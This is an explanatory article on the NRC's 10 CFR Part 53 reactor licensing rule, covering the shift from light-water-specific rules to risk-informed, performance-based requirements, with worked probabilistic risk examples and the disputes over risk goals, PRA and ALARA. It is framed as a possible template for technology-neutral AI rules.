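# 10 CFR Part 53: technology-inclusive reactor licensing as a template for technology-neutral AI rules

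## Why US reactor rules fitted only one kind of reactor

10 CFR Part 53 is a set of US federal regulations for licensing nuclear power plants. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and oversees US civilian reactors, published it on 30 March 2026. Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations (CFR) holds the federal rules on energy, and a "part" is roughly a chapter. Part 53 is "technology-inclusive", the NRC's term for a rule that applies to any reactor design, whatever its fuel or coolant. The equivalent term in AI policy is "technology-neutral". Rules that develop around one dominant design tend to fit little else, and people who draft AI rules face much the same problem as the NRC did.

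The light-water reactor, which uses ordinary water as a coolant, was the dominant design the NRC regulated. All operating US commercial reactors are of this type, and the agency spent decades adjusting its rules in response to events at working plants.

Before 2026, a company that wanted to build a power reactor had two licensing routes. Under Part 50, the older one, a company first gets a construction permit and then applies for an operating licence as the plant nears completion. In 1989 the NRC added Part 52, which offers a single combined licence to build and run a plant, with options such as advance approval of a site or a standard design. The American Action Forum's *New NRC Nuclear Reactor Licensing Rule* counts only two reactors operating under the 1989 process. The two routes differ far more in procedure than in engineering requirements. *NRC Issues New Licensing Pathway for Advanced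 Reactors* (2026), by the law firm Orrick, describes both as "largely tailored" to large light-water plants.

### A rule about metal tubes

Section 50.46 of Part 50, the emergency core cooling rule, shows how the rules were tailored to light-water reactors. The fuel in these reactors is uranium oxide pellets stacked inside thin metal tubes, called cladding, with water flowing past the tubes. If a large pipe breaks, the water escapes. The chain reaction stops, but the fuel keeps giving off heat from radioactive decay. Without a backup supply of water, the tubes overheat, react with steam and eventually break up.

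The rule dates from January 1974. Its current text, in the eCFR's *Acceptance criteria for emergency core cooling systems for light-water nuclear power reactors* (the eCFR is the government's running online edition of the Code), requires each plant to have an emergency cooling system. The applicant must then calculate how that system would perform, using an "evaluation model", which means a set of computer programs together with their assumptions and inputs. The calculation has to cover pipe breaks of many sizes, up to a complete severing of the largest pipe in the cooling circuit. And the results must stay within fixed limits:

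- The cladding may not get hotter than 2,200 °F (about 1,200 °C).
- Oxidation may nowhere eat through more than 17% of the cladding's thickness.
- The hydrogen that the reaction gives off may not exceed 1% of what the cladding around the fuel would yield if all of it reacted.

Two looser criteria require the core to keep a shape that allows cooling and to stay cool for as long as the decay heat lasts. A plant's owner who finds an error in the model that shifts the peak temperature by more than 50 °F must also report it within 30 days.

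A prescriptive requirement is a rule that says which feature, method or limit a design must have. Section 50.46 prescribes all of these.

*Review of ECCS Acceptance Criteria and Experimental Basis Evolution (2026)*, a study from Idaho National Laboratory, finds that regulators meant the limits on temperature and oxidation as surrogates for keeping the core in a coolable shape. According to a later NRC staff paper, the commissioners reasoned in 1973 that zircaloy (the zirconium alloy in the tubes) would most reliably stay in one piece during such an accident if it stayed ductile. The limits rest on a chain of reasoning in which only the last step is specific to zirconium: the public is safe if the radioactive material stays put, it stays put if coolant can still reach the fuel, coolant can reach the fuel if the tubes hold their shape, and zirconium tubes hold their shape if they get neither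 too hot nor too oxidised.

A performance-based requirement sets a result and leaves the means to the applicant. In this example it would stop at an earlier link, perhaps "the core stays coolable", or go further up to a limit on the radiation dose that people nearby receive. How far up to go is a matter of judgement, and the line between performance-based and prescriptive rules is not sharp. The 2,200 °F limit already looks like a performance target to someone designing pumps, because section 50.46 leaves their number and size open, but it is prescriptive for someone designing a reactor without zirconium tubes.

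The NRC has known about this problem for a while, even for light-water reactors. *Performance-Based Emergency Core Cooling Systems Cladding Acceptance Criteria* (NRC, 2014) proposed performance-based cladding limits, though still only for light-water reactors. The text in force in July 2026, last amended in 2007, still keeps the 2,200 °F figure and lists two cladding materials, zircaloy and ZIRLO, the latter a manufacturer's brand name.

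Regulation can also be risk-informed, which means regulators decide what to require using engineering judgement and estimates of how likely accidents are and how bad they would be. The pipe-break analysis fits this approach poorly, because an applicant must analyse the severed pipe whether such a break is expected once a century or once in a million years.

The usual tool for making the estimates is probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), a structured model of what can go wrong, how often, and with what consequences. Take the pipe break again, with invented numbers. Suppose the largest pipe breaks once in 10,000 years of operation and the emergency pumps fail once in every 1,000 demands. If the two failures are independent, both occur together once in 10 million years:

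1/10,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/10,000,000 per year

A real PRA follows many such paths, including operators' mistakes, and adds up the results. It also has to account for failures that are not independent, because an earthquake can break the pipe and disable the pumps at the same moment. The NRC has had a policy of using PRA more widely since 1995, and Part 53 relies heavily on PRA but does not define it. The draft rule included a definition, but a commenter pointed out that it did not match the one on the agency's website. In its published replies to comments, the NRC (2026) decided that it did not need to write a definition into law and deleted the one in the draft.

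### What a salt-cooled reactor had to do about it

Kairos Power, a US company, is developing a reactor cooled by molten fluoride salt. The company makes its fuel pebbles from TRISO particles, which are tiny grains of uranium fuel coated in layers of carbon and ceramic. The fuel has no metal cladding and no water around it, so the temperature at which zirconium turns brittle in steam is irrelevant to the reactor's safety.

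Section 50.46 is written for light-water reactors and does not cover a salt-cooled design, but other rules also refer to emergency core cooling. Section 50.34, which lists what a licence application must contain, calls for an analysis of emergency cooling performance and of vents that let trapped gas out of the cooling circuit. An applicant with a salt-cooled design therefore still had to deal with the light-water rule, through the general requirements for applications.

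Kairos Power tried two approaches to the requirement for Hermes, its small test reactor in Tennessee. It first asked for an exemption under section 50.12, which lets the NRC waive its own rules. The company explained that none of the accidents in its safety analysis would cause gas to build up in the vessel or the coolant lines, so the requirement was "not technically relevant" to the design. It then had to take the request through the legal tests for an exemption, starting with whether the law authorised one. Later, after discussions with NRC staff, Kairos Power's *Exemptions (Non-proprietary)* argued instead that a requirement with no technical relevance needs no exemption. The engineering had not changed, but the company and the regulator had needed another round of talks to work out what legal form the same argument should take.

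For its design as a whole, Kairos Power sorted the NRC's regulations into those that apply, those that do not, those that do not apply but are still relevant, and those that require an exemption. It submitted the result for the agency's approval, along with a separate report proposing principal design criteria for its type of reactor. The second report matters because removing the light-water items from a checklist does not add the hazards specific to salt.

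Agency staff attempted a general version of this sorting for all reactors that do not use light water, first in September 2020 and then in an update, NRC (2021). Staff thought they might draft templates for the common exemptions, but according to the NRC's 2020 paper, each application would still have to include its own exemption requests. Light-water designs could face the same problem. NuScale's small modular reactor uses light water, and the NRC still had to determine which of its rules applied to the design, according to the trade magazine POWER.

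The old rules did not shut other designs out. Kairos applied for a construction permit for Hermes under Part 50 in September 2021 and received it on 14 December 2023, according to the NRC's *Hermes* page. But POWER reports that this was the first time in more than 50 years that the NRC had cleared a reactor without water cooling for construction. The rules are surely not the only reason for so long a gap. Still, it is fair to say that every unconventional applicant had to work out what each rule was for and persuade the staff of it, and that the next applicant had to start again.

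### Forty years of preparation

The NRC's interest in other designs goes back to 8 July 1986, when it issued a policy statement on "advanced" reactors, meaning designs significantly different from the light-water plants of the day, such as gas-cooled and liquid-metal reactors. On 4 May 2006 it published an advance notice of proposed rulemaking (a request for views that comes before any draft) on risk-informed and performance-based requirements for reactors, and in October 2008 it updated the policy statement. In 2012 the agency told Congress that its safety philosophy applied to every technology but that the "specific and prescriptive aspects" of its rules "clearly focus" on light-water plants. NRC's *Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework for Advanced Reactors*, the 2024 draft of Part 53, sets out this history, which consists mostly of policy papers.

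Even in 2016, the NRC's strategy for non-light-water reactors listed a new regulatory framework only as a possible long-term goal. Staff concentrated on making the existing rules workable. The most useful result was the Licensing Modernization Project, which nuclear utilities led and the Department of Energy helped to fund. It produced a common method for deciding which accidents an applicant must analyse and which equipment matters most for safety. The commissioners approved the method in May 2020, and Part 53 is largely based on it.

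Congress forced the larger step with the Nuclear Energy Innovation and Modernization Act (NEIMA), which the President signed on 14 January 2019. The Act ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to write a "technology-inclusive, regulatory framework for optional use" by companies applying to license advanced reactors. The framework's evaluation methods must be "flexible and practicable for application to a variety of reactor technologies". The Act calls for risk-informed and performance-based techniques "where appropriate", which leaves the NRC some discretion over how to meet that requirement. The deadline was 31 December 2027 (Morgan Lewis, *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors*, 2026).

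The NRC staff began releasing draft text piece by piece in autumn 2020. By the end of August 2022 they had held 24 public meetings and received 126 letters, many of them critical. According to Nuclear News' *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule* (2026), the NRC published the formal proposal in October 2024 and took comments on it until 28 February 2025.

The ADVANCE Act, in force from 9 July 2024, required the NRC to write efficiency into its mission statement and to avoid unnecessary limits on nuclear energy. Executive Order 14300, of 23 May 2025, went much further and called for a "review and wholesale revision" of the agency's regulations. Part 53 was already well advanced by then, but both measures increased the pressure to finish it and make it flexible. The commissioners approved the final rule on 25 March 2026 (Herrera 2026, *Staff Requirements*). It was published on 30 March and took effect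 on 29 April, 20 months ahead of the deadline.

### Who may use it

*Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework for Commercial Nuclear Plants* (2026), published in the Federal Register at 91 FR 15794 and now in the eCFR, opens with a description of the rule as an "optional, technology-inclusive, performance-based framework". The rule applies to "commercial nuclear plants", a phrase chosen after some debate.

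NEIMA and the early drafts of Part 53 used the term "advanced" reactors. The statute defines these as reactors with "significant improvements" over the commercial plants under construction when it passed. Its examples include better inherent safety, but also cheaper electricity, less waste and higher thermal efficiency. The NRC thought "significant" was too vague to determine which applicants were eligible. It was also concerned that many people took "advanced" to mean safer, when a reactor could qualify under the statute by producing cheaper power. It therefore dropped the requirement that a reactor be "advanced", so conventional light-water designs may use Part 53 too. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a US advocacy group, called this a violation of NEIMA. The NRC replied that the wider term includes every reactor NEIMA requires it to include, that the Atomic Energy Act gives it authority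 over the rest, and that the safety standards in Part 53 are sufficient for any of them.

The NRC also deliberately chose the word "plant" instead of "reactor", to include the support buildings and other radioactive sources on the same site. Unlike NEIMA, which counts fusion machines as advanced reactors, Part 53 covers only fission. It defines a reactor as an apparatus "designed or used to sustain nuclear fission", and the NRC is handling fusion in a separate rulemaking. The definition omits the older requirement of a self-supporting chain reaction, so a system that needs a particle accelerator to keep fission going can qualify.

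Part 53 is optional, so a developer can still apply under Part 50 or Part 52 and seek exemptions from rules that don't fit its design. The NRC has pointed to this option in answer to complaints that Part 53 is burdensome. But it also means that Part 53 has to compete with the routes it was supposed to improve on, and those are changing. Under Executive Order 14300, the NRC has proposed an overhaul of Parts 50 and 52. *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* would let applicants offer risk-informed or performance-based alternatives to prescriptive criteria, and depart from the general design criteria without seeking an exemption. If the proposal is adopted, the developer of a salt-cooled reactor may have less reason to leave Part 50 than it had when Congress ordered the new rule.

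## How an applicant shows that a reactor is safe under Part 53

Under Part 53, an applicant starts with a limit on the radiation dose to a person near the plant and works back to the equipment needed to meet it. Designers repeat this process several times because each change of equipment changes which accidents can happen. Section 50.46, by contrast, starts with a broken pipe and a temperature limit for the metal tubes that hold the fuel. Subpart B of Part 53 (sections 53.210 to 53.270) contains the safety requirements, and Subpart C (53.400 to 53.480) covers the design and the analysis behind it.

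### One criterion with a number and one without

The eCFR text of Part 53 treats two groups of accidents differently. Section 53.210 covers design-basis accidents, which are postulated accidents analysed with fixed conservative assumptions to determine what safety-related equipment must be able to do. The applicant must show that neither of two hypothetical people would receive more than 25 rem (a unit of radiation dose to a person). The first is at the boundary of the exclusion area, the land around the reactor that the operating company controls, for any two-hour period after the release begins. The second stays at the outer edge of the surrounding low-population zone until the radioactive cloud has passed.

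NRC's *Guidance for a Technology-Inclusive, Risk-Informed, and Performance-Based Methodology* (2020) implies that an average person gets about 0.025 rem from background radiation in 30 days, so 25 rem is roughly 80 years' worth. The rule sets the dose limit and the places and exposure times it applies to, and the applicant decides how to stay under it.

Section 53.220 covers the rest of the licensing-basis events. Licensing-basis events are the event sequences that an applicant must analyse to obtain a licence. Each sequence starts with an initiating fault and continues through the successes or failures of equipment and people to a defined end state. Under paragraph (a), the plant and its staff must be capable and reliable enough to handle the events this section covers. Paragraph (b) calls for "comprehensive risk metrics", meaning measures of the risk a plant poses to the public, summed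 over its event sequences. The results must satisfy risk objectives that are "acceptable to" the NRC and provide "an appropriate level of safety".

Paragraph (b) of eCFR's *Safety criteria for licensing-basis events other than design-basis accidents* contains no number. The applicant proposes both the measure and the pass mark, and the NRC decides whether they are good enough. Industry and critics argued over whether the rule should contain numerical risk goals.

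An applicant does have something to go on. The NRC guidance endorses a method with three plant-wide measures:

- The plant may not expect to exceed a dose of 0.1 rem at the site boundary more than once a year, counting all events together.
- The average person within a mile of the boundary may not face a risk of early death above 5 in 10 million per year.
- The average person within 10 miles may not face a risk of fatal cancer above 2 in a million per year.

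The NRC wrote this guidance in June 2020 for applicants under Parts 50 and 52 whose reactors are not cooled by water. Even for them, it is voluntary. A Part 53 applicant could reasonably use the same measures, but section 53.220 does not guarantee that the NRC will accept them or that it will reject others.

### Choosing the functions and the accidents

Section 53.230 sets one primary safety function for every plant, limiting the release of radioactive material. The applicant has to work out which other functions support it. The rule gives examples, including controlling the nuclear reaction, removing heat and controlling chemical interactions, but the list for a particular plant depends on its design.

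Subpart C does prescribe some things directly. After any licensing-basis event, the plant must be able to keep the chain reaction shut down and cool the fuel over the long term. The plant must also have fire detection and suppression. These requirements cause fewer problems than section 50.46 did because they follow from fission or ordinary industrial hazards, both of which every fission reactor has to deal with.

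The applicant then chooses the events to analyse. Section 53.240 requires a range from "anticipated" sequences, which the operator should expect at least once in the plant's life, through "unlikely" to "very unlikely" ones. They must cover equipment failures, human errors, and hazards from inside and outside the plant, and must include at least one design-basis accident. But the rule has no standard list of accidents, and its definitions of the three classes contain no frequencies.

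The Licensing Modernization Project filled both gaps. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, described the project's method in *Risk-Informed Performance-Based Technology Inclusive Guidance for Advanced Reactor Licensing Basis Development* (2019). The NRC endorsed a later revision in its 2020 guidance.

Designers using this method begin with a provisional list of accidents, based on experience with other reactors and on simple techniques such as asking how each component could fail. They then build a PRA, group similar sequences into families, and classify each family by its average frequency per plant-year. A "plant" may contain several reactors, so a fault that occurs in each of ten reactors once in 1,000 years counts as a once-in-100-years event for the plant. The designers repeat the process until the list stops changing. NEI's stated aim is a process in which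 "different knowledgeable parties would come to like conclusions", which is a fair test for any rule that lets applicants choose which accidents to analyze.

### Layers of protection and the risk analysis

All of these estimates could be wrong, and the rule guards against that mainly through section 53.250, which requires defense in depth, meaning two or more independent layers of protection. The layers must compensate for gaps in knowledge and modelling, and for uncertainty about how well barriers, equipment, staff and procedures will perform. The applicant chooses the layers, but the safety analysis may not rely exclusively on a single engineered feature, human action or programme across the range of events, "no matter how robust" it is.

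The word "engineered" seems to allow an applicant to rely on physics alone, for example on a fuel that cannot get hot enough to melt. But the rule's definition of defense in depth rules out exclusive reliance on any single "layer of defense". An applicant with a very simple reactor would want to settle early with the NRC whether physics alone is enough.

Section 53.450, *Analysis requirements* in the eCFR, requires the applicant to perform a probabilistic risk assessment, "other systematic risk evaluations", or a combination. The rule does not define these other evaluations. The applicant must use the analysis to help select the events, classify the equipment, judge the defense in depth and set the controls on operation. Any computer code that models the plant's physical behavior must be qualified for the conditions in which the applicant uses it. Section 53.440 also requires the applicant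 to show, through tests, prototypes, operating experience or analysis, that each safety feature meets its design criteria.

How much PRA to require was also disputed. The alternative to PRA is mainly of interest for small, simple plants. For an earlier proposal of Part 53, the NRC drafted a guide to one alternative, called AERI, but the final text does not prescribe a method. An applicant might draw on the agency's 2020 guidance, under which a designer could assess each physical barrier and show with high confidence that the barriers will hold the radioactive material. The NRC still expected the designer to identify what could challenge the barriers and whether one failure could defeat several of them, which is much of the work of a PRA without calculating the total risk.

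### A worked example

The Licensing Modernization Project compares each event sequence with a "frequency-consequence target", a line on a graph that allows a higher dose the rarer the sequence is. The dose is the one that a person at the boundary of the exclusion area would receive over 30 days. The table gives the target from NEI, with the Part 53 names for the classes. (The NEI document uses older names for them.)

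| Class of sequence | Frequency per plant-year | Target dose |
|---|---|---|
| Anticipated | 1 in 100 or more often | 1 rem between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10, and less above that |
| Unlikely | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 | Rises from 1 to 25 rem as frequency falls |
| Very unlikely | 5 in 10 million to 1 in 10,000 | Rises from 25 to 750 rem as frequency falls |

Between these points the target is a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales.

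Now take an invented reactor. Twice in 1,000 years, on average, a fault stops its normal cooling pumps. A passive cooling system then carries the heat away by natural circulation, without pumps or electricity. It fails once in every 100 demands, and when it does, a person at the boundary receives 40 rem. The frequency of the whole sequence is:

2/1,000 × 1/100 = 2/100,000 per year

That makes it a very unlikely sequence. The target dose at this frequency, reading along the line from 25 rem at 1 in 10,000, is:

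25 × (0.0001 ÷ 0.00002)^0.64 ≈ 70 rem

The exponent is the slope of the line in that part of the graph. At 40 rem, the sequence lies inside the target.

Remove the passive system and the 40 rem release follows every time the pumps stop, so it happens 2 in 1,000 times per year. The sequence is now in the "unlikely" class, where the line starts from 1 rem at 1 in 100 and has a slightly different slope:

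1 × (0.01 ÷ 0.002)^0.70 ≈ 3 rem

A dose of 40 rem is about 13 times the target, so the reactor depends on the passive system to keep a serious release rare. Under the method, the designer classes that system as safety-related.

A 40 rem sequence can be acceptable even though section 53.210 has a limit of 25 rem, because that limit applies only to design-basis accidents. In analyzing those accidents, the applicant can count only safety-related equipment and any human actions that the rule allows. In this example the design-basis accident would be the loss of the pumps with the passive system working, and the applicant would have to show by conservative calculation that the dose stays within 25 rem. Without the passive system the dose would probably exceed 25 rem, so Part 53's own definition of safety-related equipment leads to the same answer as the target.

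Designers use the target to find out which sequences and equipment matter most. It is not a legal limit, and both NEI and the NRC warn against treating it as a line between acceptable and unacceptable results. Designers also have to consider the uncertainty in an estimate as well as its average. Suppose the upper estimate for the example's frequency is 6 in 100,000, three times the average. The target at that frequency is about 35 rem, so the sequence's 40 rem dose would exceed it. The designer would have to consider a more reliable cooling system, another layer of protection or better evidence.

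A designer also cannot ignore a sequence just because its frequency is below 5 in 10 million, where the line ends. The NRC guidance says this is not a hard cutoff, partly because a small change in conditions can sometimes dramatically change how a plant behaves.

### Three classes of equipment

Section 53.460 fixes three classes of equipment, and the applicant sorts the plant's structures, systems and components into them.

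Equipment is "safety-related" if the applicant relies on it to meet the 25 rem criterion. It must meet the NRC's full quality assurance requirements, which are in an appendix to Part 50, and its design must follow codes and standards that the NRC accepts wherever they apply. "Non-safety-related but safety-significant" equipment has a large effect on risk or provides a necessary layer of defense, but is not needed to meet that criterion. Its special treatment is chosen to suit its role and may include some of the same quality requirements. Everything else is "non-safety-significant", and the owner can buy and maintain it as ordinary commercial equipment.

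In the example, the normal cooling pumps would probably belong in the middle class, because their reliability determines how often the plant needs the passive system. If two systems could each perform a required safety function, the method lets the designer choose which one will be safety-related. This gives designers a reason to choose the simpler system, since the more complicated one can then avoid the most expensive treatment.

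The classification is reliable only if the analysis that supports it is sound. The NRC tells applicants to classify supporting equipment, and any human action that equipment needs, consistently with the function the equipment supports, even if the PRA does not model them explicitly. For example, a cooling system that works only when someone opens a valve will fail if the valve sticks or nobody opens it.

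### What replaces the single-failure criterion

Under the older approach, designers had to show that a safety system would still do its job if any one of its components failed. This single-failure criterion usually leads to duplicate equipment. In the Federal Register (2004), the NRC described its existing rules as largely "deterministic," meaning that they specify a set of events for the plant to withstand, on the assumption that equipment will fail and people will make mistakes. Protection against single failures was part of that approach.

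The criterion is easy to check, but it does not account for how reliable the components are. Two pumps that each fail once in 10 demands pass it, and so do two pumps that each fail once in 1,000. If the failures are independent, both pumps in the first pair fail together once in 100 demands, and both in the second pair once in a million. The criterion also does not require a designer to consider two independent failures at once, even when that combination is fairly likely.

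Sections 53.210 to 53.250 and the analysis requirements in 53.450 contain no single-failure criterion. Instead, under the Licensing Modernization Project's method, the designer estimates the reliability of equipment across a wide range of sequences, including those with several failures, and then separately checks that the plant has enough independent layers of defense. In its 2020 guidance, the NRC found that this made the criterion unnecessary, basing that finding mainly on the method as a whole and less on the features of the new designs. A developer who used a different method under Part 50 or 52 would have to keep the criterion or justify leaving it out.

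A reviewer can check a drawing for a duplicate pump, but verifying a failure rate of 1 in 100 takes data, and a new type of reactor has little operating history. The requirement for layered protection therefore matters more, because it still applies if the estimated failure rate turns out to be wrong.

### Operators at a plant that doesn't need them

Under Part 53, the applicant proposes the number, positions and qualifications of staff in a staffing plan, and the NRC approves the plan as part of the licence. The rule has no fixed table of how many operators must be on shift, but it does set some fixed requirements. For instance, the plan must explain how staff on shift can get help from someone who knows the plant and has a relevant degree or a professional engineer's licence.

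The larger choice comes from the design. Section 53.800 creates a class of "self-reliant-mitigation" facilities, which are plants that can deal with accidents without human action. To qualify, the applicant must show that:

- the plant meets both safety criteria without anyone doing anything to limit an accident;
- the risk analysis and the allocation of safety functions support that conclusion;
- no credible human error can disable the safety features, and no credible equipment failure calls for manual operation;
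- defense in depth doesn't depend on important human actions either.

The third condition is the most demanding because a plant that runs safely on its own could still have a switch that turns off the safety system.

At any other plant, each operator needs an individual licence and must pass a medical examination and an NRC-approved exam to get it. The licence lasts six years, with a new medical and a requalification exam at least every two years. At a self-reliant plant, under the eCFR text, anyone whose job may involve the controls has a general licence, provided that they follow its conditions. They do not apply to the NRC individually and are exempt from the two-yearly medical requirement. The company runs the training and exams under an NRC-approved programme, sets a suitable interval for requalification, and sends the agency a list of its operators each year.

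Someone must still monitor the reactor continuously and be able to shut it down immediately from where they are. Drug and alcohol rules still apply, and the NRC can suspend an individual's general licence. The company must keep the design within the conditions of section 53.800, so a later modification that made the plant dependent on its operators would undermine the basis for the lighter licensing.

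### The site, and keeping the analysis true

Siting requirements also depend on the reactor's performance. Every site needs an exclusion area and a low-population zone, but section 53.530 does not set the size of either in miles. The applicant draws the boundaries and uses the design-basis accident analysis to confirm that the dose at each stays within 25 rem. The nearest densely populated centre of more than about 25,000 people must be at least one and a third times as far from the reactor as the outer edge of the low-population zone.

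If accidents at a reactor would release so little radioactive material that the zone can end 300 metres away, the town could in principle begin at 400 metres. An applicant can also ask the NRC to accept a closer site by comparing the risks to society with the benefits. Areas of low population density are still preferred under Part 53, and the site must allow for adequate emergency and security plans.

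Section 53.510 requires the applicant to study the site and establish how severe an earthquake, flood or other external event the safety-related equipment must withstand, allowing for uncertainty in the data. The same reactor design may therefore need different protection at different sites.

Once the plant is running, the operator must keep its performance in line with the analysis. Technical specifications set minimum performance levels for safety-related equipment, and if the plant falls below one, the operator must shut it down or take a permitted remedial action. The operator must also monitor the condition of equipment in the two higher safety classes and evaluate that monitoring at least every 24 months. It must assess the risk that maintenance would add before starting the work, and update the PRA or other risk evaluation at least every five years.

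In the example, if the passive cooling system turned out to fail once in 20 demands instead of once in 100, the 40 rem sequence would have a frequency of 1 in 10,000 per year. The target at that frequency is 25 rem, so the plant would exceed a target that its analysis had shown it meeting. Section 53.715 requires corrective action when equipment misses its reliability goals.

Part 53 also controls deliberate changes. Section 53.710 requires the company to specify who can authorise a change to the configuration of safety-significant equipment, and every affected part of the organisation must approve the change. Section 53.1565 governs changes to the approved staffing plan and operator training programmes. Plants under Parts 50 and 52 use the tests in section 50.59 to decide which modifications need the NRC's approval in advance. In NEI 22-05, the industry adapted its guidance on those tests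 to the Licensing Modernization Project's method. The NRC notes in a guide on the same subject that it may update the guide for plants licensed under Part 53.

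## What industry and critics disputed, and how the rule has fared

The NRC's October 2024 proposal drew 152 submissions, which the agency sorted into 915 comments. The numbering in the NRC's published replies shows that one company, Hybrid Power Technologies, sent at least 44 of the submissions and one individual sent at least 28. Much of the argument had begun with the staff's 2022 drafts, and the commissioners had settled several of the largest questions before the formal comment period opened.

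### Should the rule contain numerical risk goals?

In August 1986 the NRC adopted a policy that nuclear plants should not add significantly to the other risks people live with. It put this into two numbers, the quantitative health objectives. Accidents at a plant should add no more than 0.1% to a nearby resident's risk of dying in other kinds of accident, and no more than 0.1% to the risk of dying of cancer from other causes. With rounded US death rates from the period, that gives the two figures in the NRC's 2020 guidance:

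5/10,000 × 0.001 = 5 in 10 million per year for early death

2/1,000 × 0.001 = 2 in a million per year for fatal cancer

For decades these were agency goals that no plant had a legal duty to meet. The draft the staff sent to the commissioners in March 2023 would have written them into section 53.220.

The Breakthrough Institute's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Charts a Path Forward on Part 53* describes a consensus among interested parties that the health objectives should be removed. The institute, an environmental research centre in California that favours nuclear power, argued that no operator could show compliance because the health effects were too small to measure while a plant was running. The effects would indeed be small. If 100,000 people live within 10 miles, about 200 of them die of cancer each year anyway, and a plant exactly at the objective would add one death every five years.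 An operator could still show compliance by calculating the risk, so the objection is strongest against a rule that requires continuous proof.

In a decision memorandum of 4 March 2024, the commissioners removed the numerical objectives. Each applicant would instead propose its own measure of the plant's total risk. They added that approval of a measure would not by itself show that a plant was safe enough, and that operators would not have to demonstrate it continuously. In edits to the draft, which the NRC published with the decision, one commissioner described the objectives as "inappropriately codifying" what had always been policy. Senators from both parties praised the decision, according to Utility Dive.

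The replacement then drew complaints from both sides. The Union of Concerned Scientists told the NRC that the new requirement was subjective and would make it harder to ensure that new reactors were as safe as existing ones. Another commenter said the agency had taken years to develop its existing measures, and an applicant could hardly develop one and get it approved within a single application. The commenter predicted that applicants would fall back on the health objectives, and that those that didn't might face different standards for similar plants. NEI wanted the risk measure moved from the rule to guidance. One member of the public wanted the health objectives restored, arguing that health should come before efficiency.

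The NRC did not change section 53.220 in response. It called the health objectives "one acceptable approach" and promised a guide on other approaches. It also said it could not simply require the measure that light-water plants use, the frequency of core damage, because "core damage" may have no clear meaning in a molten salt reactor.

In *Comprehensive Risk Metrics for Nuclear Reactor Regulation* (2024), the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, a group that promotes advanced reactors, argued that comprehensive risk metrics could make a complete technology-inclusive framework possible. The Breakthrough Institute is less hopeful in *Part 53*, its assessment of the final rule. It expects most applicants to use the established benchmarks, which creates "an implicit standard without the clarity of an explicit one".

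That criticism seems right. A rule can include a number without settling what happens to a plant that misses it. The commissioners had already answered much of the objection to the numbers by deciding that operators need not prove compliance continuously, and they could have kept the numbers on that condition.

The 25 rem dose limit for design-basis accidents, which stayed in the rule, was criticized as too high. One commenter noted that the Environmental Protection Agency recommends sheltering or evacuating people at projected doses of 1 to 5 rem, and that the International Commission on Radiological Protection recommends 2 to 10 rem for the public in an accident. The NRC replied that 25 rem is a tool for designing equipment and "not presented as" an acceptable dose. But anyone who reads section 53.210 without its footnote will probably think 25 rem is an acceptable dose.

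### Must every applicant do a full probabilistic risk assessment?

The 2022 draft had two complete sets of requirements. Framework A relied on probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) throughout. Framework B was open to any technology but closer to the traditional approach of Parts 50 and 52. NRC staff wrote it because developers had asked for more flexibility over PRA. According to a later staff paper, it might have suited simple designs, or companies that hoped to sell reactors in countries whose regulators expect a more deterministic analysis. In 2022 the staff discussed Framework B at three public meetings and at two meetings of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, the NRC's statutory panel of expert advisers.

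Framework B included AERI, an alternative that let some small reactors avoid a full PRA. The Breakthrough Institute thought AERI was nearly useless. ANS Nuclear Cafe's *Breakthrough Institute tells NRC to "go back to the drawing board"* (2022) reports its complaint that an applicant would have to assume the worst accident happened every year of the reactor's life. Only a reactor that could release almost nothing would pass. The assumption spares the applicant from estimating how often the accident happens, which is the hard part of a PRA for a new design, but it also gives the applicant no credit for the accident being rare.

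In March 2024 the commissioners rejected Framework B and asked the staff for a paper on whether to update Parts 50 and 52, give the framework its own part, or write a shorter rule and put the methods in guidance. The commissioners also told the staff not to treat industry standards for probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) as a strict checklist.

That left a proposal with one framework and a requirement for probabilistic risk assessment (PRA). Many commenters opposed the PRA requirement. Some argued that a PRA took more work than a simple reactor justified. Others pointed out that the NRC had approved construction of Kairos Power's Hermes reactor without a strict PRA. Another criticism was that PRA is oversold, because it cannot list every possible accident and nobody can check its results directly against data. One commenter wanted a small panel of specialists to judge each new type of reactor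 until it had run for five to seven years.

The NRC conceded the main point and allowed "other systematic risk evaluations" as a supplement or possibly an alternative, though it acknowledged that these methods were still under development. It refused to let an applicant base the whole case on one bounding accident. It argued that analyzing a single event could not settle staffing, maintenance and the treatment of equipment, and that relying on one "does not comport to any systematic engineering approach".

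Industry does not seem to have taken that as final. In *New Regulatory Frameworks*, a presentation for NEI, Facemire (2026) lists the "maximum hypothetical accident" among the approaches that should be acceptable under Part 53. Facemire also notes that guidance on the alternatives is still an early draft, and that NRC staff will find an application built around PRA easier to review. The rule therefore allows a developer to avoid PRA, but the developer would have no settled method to follow and would run some risk of a long argument with the reviewers.

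A smaller dispute concerned who gets to see the probabilistic risk assessment. Applicants submit a description of the assessment and its results instead of the whole model, and one commenter objected that this would prevent states and the public from checking it. The NRC answered that Part 52 had once required the full material, which proved too bulky to be practical, and that Part 53 applications would contain more detail than recent Part 52 ones.

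### Should doses be as low as reasonably achievable?

US radiation rules limit the dose a worker or member of the public may receive, and they also require operators to reduce doses below those limits to a level "as low as is reasonably achievable", or ALARA. *How could loosened radiation exposure rules affect public health?* (Pappas, 2026) traces this principle to the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that cancer risk rises in proportion to dose and that no dose is completely safe, so any reduction has some benefit. At low doses, however, it is very hard to tell which cancers radiation caused.

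The 2022 draft applied ALARA to the design of a reactor as well as its operation. The Breakthrough Institute called this an invitation to "endlessly ratchet" the requirements, since a regulator can always ask whether a little more shielding would be reasonable. The commissioners ruled out ALARA design requirements in 2024. NEI and the United States Nuclear Industry Council then asked the NRC to delete the remaining ALARA provisions, because Part 20, the general radiation rules, already applied to every licensee. The NRC agreed and removed the term from Part 53. Little changed for people living near a plant, because operators still had to follow ALARA under Part 20.

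The larger change came in mid-2026, when the NRC proposed removing ALARA from all its regulations. Operators would instead take set precautions that become stricter as a worker's dose approaches the limit. The agency argued that ALARA is too subjective and that inspectors could enforce it inconsistently. It forecast savings of about $9.5 million a year for industry, which is modest for a change that would affect every kind of NRC licensee.

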